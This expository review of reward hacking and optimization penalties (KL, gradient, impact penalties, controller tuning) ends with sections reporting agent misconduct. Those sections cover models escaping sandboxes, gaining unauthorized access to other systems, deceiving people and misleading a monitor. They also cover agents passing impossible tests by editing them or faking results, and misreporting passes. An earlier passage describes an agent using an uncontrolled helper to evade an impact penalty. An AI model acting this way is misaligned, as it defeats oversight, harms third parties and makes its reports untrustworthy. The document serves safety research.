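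The opposite can happen when the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on every problem. Training then never discourages that answer, and under one common algorithm the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 66 percentage points. Keeping the original proportions would have been much better. According to Li and colleagues, the penalty helps only if the reference policy's mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach, and a designer seldom knows this in advance. The experiment is tiny and the researchers planted the errors, but the argument about fixed proportions doesn't depend on the size of the model.

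A policy can also exploit a loophole close to its normal behavior without moving far, as the copied news summaries showed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a case that involved no retraining. An automatic change to a system's instructions raised its pass rate on one of a judge model's tests from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system found defects no more precisely than before. It had picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly. Because one line can alter a model's behavior more than a page does, limiting the number of words changed would not have helped much.

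### Where the agent ends up

An agent that takes many actions in a row can also go badly wrong through a series of small departures from its original policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin for simulated diabetic patients. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program learns to make each dose slightly smaller than the original policy would have. Over many doses, the patients' blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

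Suppose the reference policy is a random walk that steps left or right with equal probability, and training raises the probability of a step to the right to 0.55. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps the agent is on average 100 steps to the right, while the reference policy usually stays within about 32 steps of the start. Now suppose another agent alternates between right and left. Its actions are much less random than the reference policy's, so its KL divergence is 0.69 nats per step, nearly 140 times as much, yet it never gets more than one step from the start. A penalty on the average change in actions would therefore fall mainly on the agent that stays near the start.

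Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time the agent spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, with later times counting for less. They also replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average ratio of new to reference probability, minus 1. For a policy that always takes an action with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, the KL divergence is 9.2 and the chi-squared divergence is 9,999. Their penalty uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is about 100 in this case.

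This choice comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

If r is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 must raise the true reward by at least 0.375. If it raises the proxy by less than 0.6, the true reward is not guaranteed to rise. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like this. But to use the formula, a designer has to know r, which requires measuring the true reward at least on the reference policy's behavior.

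They tested the idea on several simulated tasks. These are the true rewards on three of them, with the best setting for each penalty, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions | Traffic control (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
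| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In the insulin task, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but brought no improvement, while the penalty on states achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the traffic task, where a few self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps to raise the highway's average speed, the penalty on actions worked fairly well. A version that compared states without actions did much worse, at −2.18. In the pandemic task, every penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

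For a chatbot that gives a single response, distance in states and distance in actions are the same, so this work adds little to ordinary training on human preferences beyond a small gain from the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two distances to differ once developers train agents over long conversations or with tools. Distance in states is then harder to measure. They had to train a second network to tell the two policies' states apart, which is manageable when the state is a blood-sugar reading. The state of an agent on the internet includes files, accounts and other people's computers, and a network can compare only the parts that someone records.

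### How steep the reward is

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize the square of the gradient instead of distance from a reference. The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes as the model's parameters change. The researchers reason that a false reward often sits on a narrow peak. If an odd arrangement of brackets fools a judge model, a slightly different arrangement may not, whereas a good explanation stays good after small changes.

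Suppose the reward falls by kx²/2 at a distance x from a peak. The squared gradient is then k²x². At x = 0.1, that is 0.01 for a broad peak with k = 1 and 100 for a narrow one with k = 100. At the exact top it is zero for both, so the penalty steers the model while training is still moving the parameters around.

The researchers trained small models on school mathematics, with either a rule-based reward for format and correctness or a score from a judge model. The judge knew the right answer, but the models learned to confuse it with stray brackets and invented formatting. Test accuracy came out as follows:

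| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty protected the larger model from the judge's errors but slowed the smaller one when the reward was sound. The gradient penalty did better in all four cases, and also when the reward came from a model of people's preferences. There, the largest policy's win rate was 59.2 percent with the gradient penalty and 52.8 percent with the KL penalty.

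In another experiment, they trained with a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. In theory, the best policy after several replacements is the same as the best policy under a proportionally lighter KL penalty. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with replacements won 78.1 percent of comparisons, while one trained with a fixed reference won 62.2 percent, and no lighter penalty matched the result with replacements. The path training takes can therefore matter, as well as how far it moves the policy.

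The gradient penalty fails if the false reward is broad. A verifier that checks only the last two digits accepts a huge range of wrong answers, and the reward doesn't change steeply among them. In the simulation by Moya and colleagues described earlier, a penalty of this kind couldn't distinguish correct answers from hacks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a low gradient might give false reassurance in such cases. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. Of all the candidates, this penalty is the least like effort, because it measures how fragile a reward is. An agent could do something drastic without penalty as long as small variations on it scored equally well.

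### Effects on the world

None of these measures captures how much an agent changes its environment, which is what most people worry about. *Impact penalties* are meant to discourage such changes. Two well-known versions measure a change by its effect on the agent's options. *Relative reachability*, developed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been otherwise. Breaking a vase counts, because no later action can make the vase intact again. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the agent extra goals that it never pursues and penalizes any change in how well the agent could achieve them, compared with doing nothing.

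The attainable-utility and relative-reachability penalties differ when an agent gains power. Suppose one of the extra goals is to collect metal, and an idle agent could collect 10 units. If the agent breaks its only tool, it could collect none, and the attainable-utility penalty is 10. If it takes over a factory, it could collect 1,000, and the penalty is 990. Relative reachability would penalize breaking the tool but not taking over the factory, as long as the agent could still reach every earlier state.

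Both need a *baseline*, a version of events to compare with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause and has a reason to stop other people from making them. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work to match it. For example, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then break the vase. Turner's version avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. In small grid worlds, it kept a learning agent from pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck and from disabling its own off switch. Later work got useful results in a larger game using a single, randomly generated extra goal.

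Stuart Armstrong objected that both penalties are defined by what the agent itself can do. Suppose the agent builds a helper that pursues the same task but doesn't take orders. If the helper takes over the factory, the agent still can't collect more than 10 units of metal, so its attainable utility hasn't changed and the penalty is close to zero. If the agent's abilities do start to change, the helper can keep them at the old level, by obstructing the agent if necessary. The agent is penalized only for how building the helper changed its own options, even though the world may have changed enormously.

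Counts of tokens or tool calls are easier to compute, but like the budgets described earlier, they leave out whatever a program does after the agent starts it. When a helper program or subagent runs in the same harness as the agent, a designer can add its effort to the agent's total. This is simple for ordinary subagents, but it doesn't work for a program on someone else's machine or a person whom the agent has persuaded to do something.

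A comparison of states has an advantage here because it counts a change regardless of who caused it. A penalty on occupancy, for example, rises when a helper takes over the factory, but only if the designer thought to include the factory's ownership in the state.

### Evidence that would separate the measures

The experiments so far mostly compare similar measures. Ye and colleagues compare ways of penalizing calls, and Laidlaw and colleagues compare distances. A more useful test would run the same agents in a sealed computer system where researchers could record every deleted file, leaked password and unwanted purchase. They could then take runs that completed the task about equally well and check which measure of effort best matched their ranking by damage. Without similar levels of success, an agent that did nothing would rank best. Researchers would also have to say how they chose the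 strength of each penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues reported the setting with the best true reward, and Ono and colleagues chose theirs by the stronger model's verdict, but a developer with only a proxy can't use either method.

The ranking of these measures would probably depend on the flaw. If the damage builds up through many slightly altered actions, a penalty on states should work better than one on actions, as it did with insulin. A narrow error in a judge model should favor the gradient penalty, but a broad error should make it fail. If the loophole is already common in the reference policy, penalizing distance from that policy won't help much, however the distance is measured. A fair test would include all of these cases and at least one task where the agent could have a helper do the work. If one measure ranked first on most of them, there would be a strong case for using it. A gradient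 penalty that held up against broad errors would be surprising and worth investigating.

The researchers would need to check the ranking again after training the agents under each penalty. The number of tool calls might correlate quite well with damage among agents trained without a penalty on calls. With the penalty, an agent has a reason to do more with each call, so the number of calls may fall while the damage stays the same.

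## Whether the right strength can be found

A designer who has decided what to penalize still has to decide how heavily. Control engineers often start with *Bryson's rule*, named after the engineer Arthur Bryson. For each quantity in the cost function, they pick the largest value they would accept and set the weight to 1 divided by the square of that value. Each term then equals 1 when its quantity reaches that value, so errors in degrees and pushes in volts become comparable.

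Bryson's rule supplies only a first guess, which the engineer improves by simulating and retuning. On the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, for example, an engineer might accept errors up to 0.5 and pushes up to 2. The rule gives q = 4 and r = 0.25, and the LQR formula then gives a gain of 5.12. In a simulation that starts from an error of 0.5, the first push is 2.56, which exceeds the limit of 2. Doubling r lowers the gain to 4 and the first push to exactly 2.

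Retuning works because the simulation shows the errors and pushes that the engineer cares about. A developer training a language model can measure the proxy reward and the KL divergence, but usually not the true reward.

### Prices and budgets

A designer can charge for KL divergence or cap it, and for a given reward both methods can lead to the same policy. Suppose that under a penalty with coefficient β, the best policy has an average reward of G and a divergence of K. Any other policy, with reward G′ and divergence K′, does no better under the penalty, so

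G′ − βK′ ≤ G − βK, which means G′ ≤ G − β(K − K′).

If the other policy keeps to a budget of K nats, K′ is at most K, so G′ is at most G. The best policy under the penalty is therefore also the best policy within the budget. A slightly larger budget would raise the best achievable reward by β points per extra nat, where β is the penalty's coefficient.

The two methods differ once the reward changes. A budget, like any cap, holds however large the error in the reward is, but a penalty protects better against small errors. In the earlier example, where a 1-in-10,000 hack led by 9 points, a penalty with β = 1 and a budget of 3.4 nats both let its probability reach 45 percent. If the hack leads by only 1 point, the penalty holds it to 0.03 percent, but an optimizer with the same budget still raises it to 45 percent. A designer who doesn't know the size of the errors can't tell which method to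 prefer.

### Controllers that set the price

A designer who prefers a budget can let a feedback controller find the price. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training. At each step the controller computed

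e = (divergence − target) / target,

limited e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller treats as 0.2. It raises β by 2 percent a step and takes 35 steps to double it. Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller. But each change builds on the last, so the logarithm of β adds up past errors, as an integral controller does.

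Integral controllers tend to respond late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with an adaptive KL coefficient that started at 0.05. Halfway through, the proxy reward began to fall because the policy had moved far from its reference and the penalty had grown large enough to outweigh the reward. Without any KL control, the same algorithm reached a higher proxy reward, but with a much higher KL divergence.

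*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes a similar problem in agents that must keep a measured quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The usual method penalizes that quantity with a coefficient λ, a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, it adds to λ a multiple of the quantity minus its limit, without letting λ fall below zero. The paper points out that this is integral control, with the limit as the set point.

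A small example shows why it overshoots. Let x be the excess cost. Suppose the pursuit of reward raises the cost by one unit per unit of time, and each unit of λ lowers it at the same rate. Then

dx/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = x.

The right value of λ is 1. If x and λ both start at zero, the solution is x = sin t and λ = 1 − cos t, so the cost swings above and below its limit forever. The multiplier λ keeps rising while the cost is too high, so it reaches its peak of 2 just as the cost returns to the limit. Real training usually has some damping of its own, but often not enough.

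As a remedy, Stooke and colleagues add a term proportional to the present excess. In the example, λ becomes the accumulated excess plus 2x. The excess then follows x = t e⁻ᵗ, which rises to 0.37 and falls back toward zero without going negative, and λ never exceeds 1.14. A third term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so λ can increase before the agent reaches the limit. With all three terms, λ follows the same kind of rule as an ordinary industrial controller, known as PID (proportional, integral, derivative).

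They tested it in Safety Gym, where simulated robots cross a floor full of hazards to reach a goal. With the usual multiplier, unsafe behavior overshot its limit or oscillated in most of the environments. The proportional term reduced violations of the limit in all four environments they compared in detail, over a wide range of integral gains. A very high integral gain also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term removed overshoot that the other two terms left.

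Stooke and colleagues still chose the controller's gains by hand, and multiplying all the rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing those gains by ten. They largely fixed this sensitivity to reward scale by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then went almost identically for rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

The robots' designers also had a cost the simulator could count and a limit they had chosen. A KL controller can count nats just as reliably, but holding a policy at 8 nats doesn't show whether 8 is a good number. Developers have often relied on experience to choose one. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because in the researchers' experience such runs tended to produce repetitive reward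 hacking. This is close to Bryson's rule, with 20 nats as the largest acceptable value.

Another method needs fewer trial runs. In the earlier formula for the best policy, halving β squares the factor exp(reward/β). Suppose a response had a probability of 1 percent in the reference policy and has 5 percent now. Its odds have grown by a factor of 5.2. With half the penalty, they would have grown by a factor of 27, to a probability of about 22 percent. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this relation to estimate the effect of a different β without training again, and sets a separate coefficient for each training example. The estimate assumes that training has found the best policy for the current β. It predicts only how the policy would change, so someone still has to judge whether the change would be an improvement.

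### Where the true reward peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so that they could compute the true reward and measure over-optimization. They called this model's score the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

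With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

R = d (s − c ln d),

where s and c are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = s/c − 1. If s is 1 and c is 0.4, the best divergence is 20 nats. If c is 0.5, it is 7.4. A modest error in c therefore moves the best stopping point a long way, although the cost of a miss can be tolerable. Someone who stopped at 20 nats when the peak was at 7.4 would lose 18 percent of the possible gain. By 55 nats the whole gain would be gone.

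The curves were regular enough to predict. Gao and colleagues also studied *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. A formula they fitted to data for n up to 1,000 correctly predicted the gold reward for n up to 60,000. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. But fitting them requires the gold reward, and they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score alone. The best divergence for one method also doesn't carry over to another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization.

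*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given divergence from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had much the same effect as *early stopping*, or ending the training run sooner. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, though they warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues later found that periodically replacing the reference policy beat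 any fixed penalty, which suggests that Gao's result does not hold everywhere.

Where the result holds, early stopping has a practical advantage. A single run passes through every divergence up to its final one, so a developer can save copies of the model along the way and compare them afterwards, whereas testing each value of β takes a separate run. Both methods still require a way to judge the copies. Gao and colleagues had a gold model, but a developer would need ratings from people or a stronger model, and those ratings would contain errors of their own.

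Collecting new comparisons during training should also move the peak. If developers retrain the reward model at k evenly spaced points and the constants stay the same each time, the formula predicts an extra gain of c d ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

### Whether theory can supply the number

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer must tell an agent before it is safe to let it optimize without restraint. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best a policy can do without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot that falls over and lies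 still follows such a policy. The lower baseline is what a capable agent achieves by maximizing an arbitrary reward, which might lead it to rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

They prove that a proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent would have of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that comes up heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one whose probability is slightly above the lower baseline.

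With values of 0.5 and 0.001 for those probabilities, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A person who chooses between two responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons. D is divided by p because the agent may be unable to achieve a given safe outcome, so the designer in effect has to supply a list of safe outcomes long enough to include one that the agent can achieve.

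The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward, with p now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume that every outcome in a group is equally achievable. This is doubtful for a broad group such as "the power grid stays on". A capable agent could nearly always keep the grid on, even though it couldn't control the exact sequence of meter readings. If p is 0.9, the bound in the example falls from 4 billion bits to less than 5. The theorem is therefore less worrying if a designer's wishes mostly divide into broad groups like this one, but nobody has measured how far they do.

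Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β, so its optimization pressure is 1/β. If some of the starting policies are really better than others, they prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a pressure at which the agent beats the higher baseline. An intermediate pressure can thus be better than both doing nothing useful and optimizing without limit. But the theorem only establishes that such a proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't show that a particular designer's proxy is one of them or provide a method for finding the pressure.

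The difficulty shows up in a simple case. A very small pressure changes the average true reward by roughly the pressure times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward among the starting policies. A proxy that is positively correlated with the true reward therefore helps if the pressure is low enough. To see how low that is, suppose the proxy score x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true reward is x − h x², where h measures how fast extreme scores become harmful. Under the best policy, the mean of x equals the pressure, and the average true reward changes as follows:

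| Optimization pressure (1/β) | Change in true reward, h = 0.1 | Change in true reward, h = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.9 | +0.99 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +4.75 |
| 10 | 0 | +9 |
| 50 | −200 | +25 |
| 100 | −900 | 0 |

The best pressure is 5 in one case and 50 in the other. Before training, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.99 in the first case and 0.9999 in the second, so both proxies look excellent. Careful measurement of the starting policies' true rewards could distinguish the two curves. But choosing a pressure of 50 from that measurement would assume that the curve keeps its shape at scores far beyond any that the starting policies produce.

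Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this difficulty is general. Whether further optimization helps, stops helping or does harm depends largely on whether the gap between the proxy and the true goal has heavier tails than the goal itself. Nobody can work out the tails of that gap without a mathematical description of the true goal, and a developer who had one could train on it directly. They conclude that developers can't know in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. They propose either stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or limiting the model's capacity so that it can't be optimized further.

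This agrees with Goldilocks' Law, since a best pressure can exist without anyone being able to calculate it. But the proposal has a weakness, because a safety margin has to be measured from some estimate of the best pressure. In the example, a developer who chose a pressure of 25, thinking it was a cautious half of the best value, would do well if h were 0.01 but lose 37.5 points if h were 0.1. Maier and colleagues also call the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but the mathematical results they cite cover particular families of distributions and don't show how common that case is.

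Their argument is stronger against choosing the pressure beforehand than against finding it along the way. A developer could raise the pressure in steps and check the true reward after each one. In the table's first case, the gain is smaller at 10 than at 5, so the developer would see the decline long before the loss of 200. Engineers simulate and retune in a similar way, but here people's judgments replace the simulation. This approach works only if the checks measure the right thing and the damage appears gradually. Gao and colleagues warn that their smooth curves may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

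### Reasoning models without the penalty

In 2025 several developers set the KL coefficient to zero when they trained models to reason at length about mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and university researchers, explains that the KL penalty suits training on human preferences, where the model should stay close to where it started, but that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The DAPO system also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, because reward models are prone to hacking. It scored 50 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with half the training steps of an earlier DeepSeek model that was built on the same base and scored 47 percent.

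The KL penalty would be large because the model must move far from its starting point, but that doesn't show that moving is harmless. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. The researchers list the gain from each of their other changes, which together raised the score from 30 to 50, but they list no gain for removing the KL term. They also kept a penalty on response length, which worked as a dead band followed by a penalty on effort. It was zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rose steadily to a full point at 20,480.

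In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes with plain PPO and no KL penalty, and training stayed stable. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and argued that a reward this simple leaves no room for hacking. The verifier that checked only two digits shows that a simple reward can still be wrong, but Hu and colleagues lowered the risk by leaving out multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their program could not grade reliably. Their training also had other restraints. Each update averaged over 8,192 responses, and they updated the policy only once before generating new ones.

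Experiments that changed only the penalty provide more direct evidence. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such projects, the Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty limited the growth of response length. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which the penalty pulled the model back until its divergence was close to zero. Its AIME score then stopped improving, and the developers set β to zero for their released models. The survey also lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL, which kept the penalty and still reported large improvements.

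*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about space and distance easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented the collapse. By the formula for the best policy, a penalty that small would let a one-point lead in reward multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so it places practically no limit on where training could end up. It probably helped by steadying the individual updates. If so, developers can't use a formula for the best final policy to work out how large β needs to be.

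Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, varied β while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle and got the best results with 0.0075 and 0.01. A value of 0.04, which an earlier DeepSeek project had used for a 7-billion-parameter model, made accuracy much lower. Below 0.0075, accuracy didn't improve, the updates became larger and less stable, and the model began to give short answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned the reward. Lian regards this as reward hacking and attributes it to the algorithm's averaging over each response, which favored short ones. Changing the averaging method or giving more reward for the required format countered it.

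The best β in Lian's experiments depended on the rest of the training setup. Training without a penalty went badly with only two responses per question but well with larger groups, and Lian's best overall results came from a version of DAPO, which has no KL penalty. A β copied from another project is therefore a guess, like the first weights from Bryson's rule.

Developers still use the penalty on some large models, too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model that at first almost never reasoned step by step. Its developers wanted to make this rare reasoning much more common, a situation in which DAPO's developers had found the penalty unnecessary. Ring-Zero's developers still penalized divergence from a frozen reference model to keep training stable.

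These developers could tune β by trial because they had something close to an engineer's simulation. A program could check the answers, and the developers could follow accuracy on test questions throughout a run. Test accuracy tells them much less about abilities that the tests leave out. Dierking and colleagues found that such abilities can fail at different times. As they trained models harder towards one side of a disagreement, some models stopped choosing the other side's multiple-choice answer when instructed to, but could still argue for that side in writing. With further training, those models also became worse at arguing for it. A developer who tested only the written arguments would have stopped training after the models had already stopped following the multiple-choice instructions.

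## What agents do when a limit stops them short of the goal

An agent will sometimes reach a limit before it reaches its goal, whatever its designer penalizes and however heavily. A two-kilowatt heater at its limit keeps running at full power, but a blocked AI agent can either report the problem and stop or look for another route. How often agents do each varies greatly with the model, its instructions and the opportunities available to it.

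### Two developers' accounts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to a chat channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on a public website. The model spent an hour getting past the restriction on outside access and then made the public submission, a step on which earlier models had given up.

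OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like this. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The account gives no rates for the old models or the new one, so the size of the change is unknown.

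In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security exercises that ran without the usual safeguards. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The two recurring faults Anthropic names are biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

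Anthropic then built simulations to see how often its models would behave this way. In one, the only solution to a security exercise lay outside the scope that the instructions allowed, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In the other, the agent could not finish an ordinary programming job without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. These are the results for five of the models:

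| Model | Severely harmful action, security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox, programming job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic advises caution about these rates. An automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to draw out bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often real users set tasks with no permitted solution. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly reasoned that at least part of its situation was fake. During the real incident, Claude Mythos 5 had also reasoned that it was in a simulation, which makes these results more worrying than if the model behaved badly only in simulations.

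That reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

### Tasks that no one can complete honestly

Incidents alone don't show how often agents cheat, because nobody knows how many other agents met a similar obstacle and stopped. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this rate by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written task. For example, if the task asks for a function that recognizes prime numbers, a changed test might require it to answer that 7 is not prime. A program that follows the written task can't pass, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate. Agents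 had instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of 349 tasks from real software projects when one test had a wrong expected value, and on 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on 2.9 percent of 103 shorter, self-contained problems where one test had a wrong expected value. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected value.

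The models in that study are now old. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on similar problems with newer models and 20,111 agents. Each agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, report the test, or violate its instructions by cheating. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

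Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Once the team's shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

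Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is too large for error of that size to explain.

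Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026 found no such relationship, according to CyberScoop, and the institute's researchers pointed to training methods instead. Gray Swan's results support the institute's finding, since some of the strongest models had the lowest rates.

### How far the comparison with windup goes

An agent given an impossible task resembles a controller in windup, because a limit prevents both from meeting a demand. If agents accumulated failures as a controller accumulates error, some internal quantity should rise with each failure, push the agent towards cheating, and fall once cheating ended the failures.

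In *Breaking Bad* (2026), Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues looked for such a quantity in three open models. They had each model write short stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks going well or badly. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two sets of stories gave them a measure they call *task badness*.

On impossible programming tasks, task badness in Qwen3.6-27B rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the overall size of the model's activations during the ten turns before the model cheated, then fell to 0.8 percent by the end of the run. In runs without cheating, task badness rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the comparable turns and was still 5.6 percent at the end.

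The researchers then altered task badness directly. On one task where Qwen cheated in 97 percent of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut cheating to 39 percent, and subtracting twice as much cut it to zero. This resembles back-calculation, which reduces a controller's stored total, and subtracting too much causes trouble in both cases. With the larger amount, in 13 of 20 runs Qwen repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. With the moderate amount, it still recognized that the tests were impossible, but when it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts rather than stopping.

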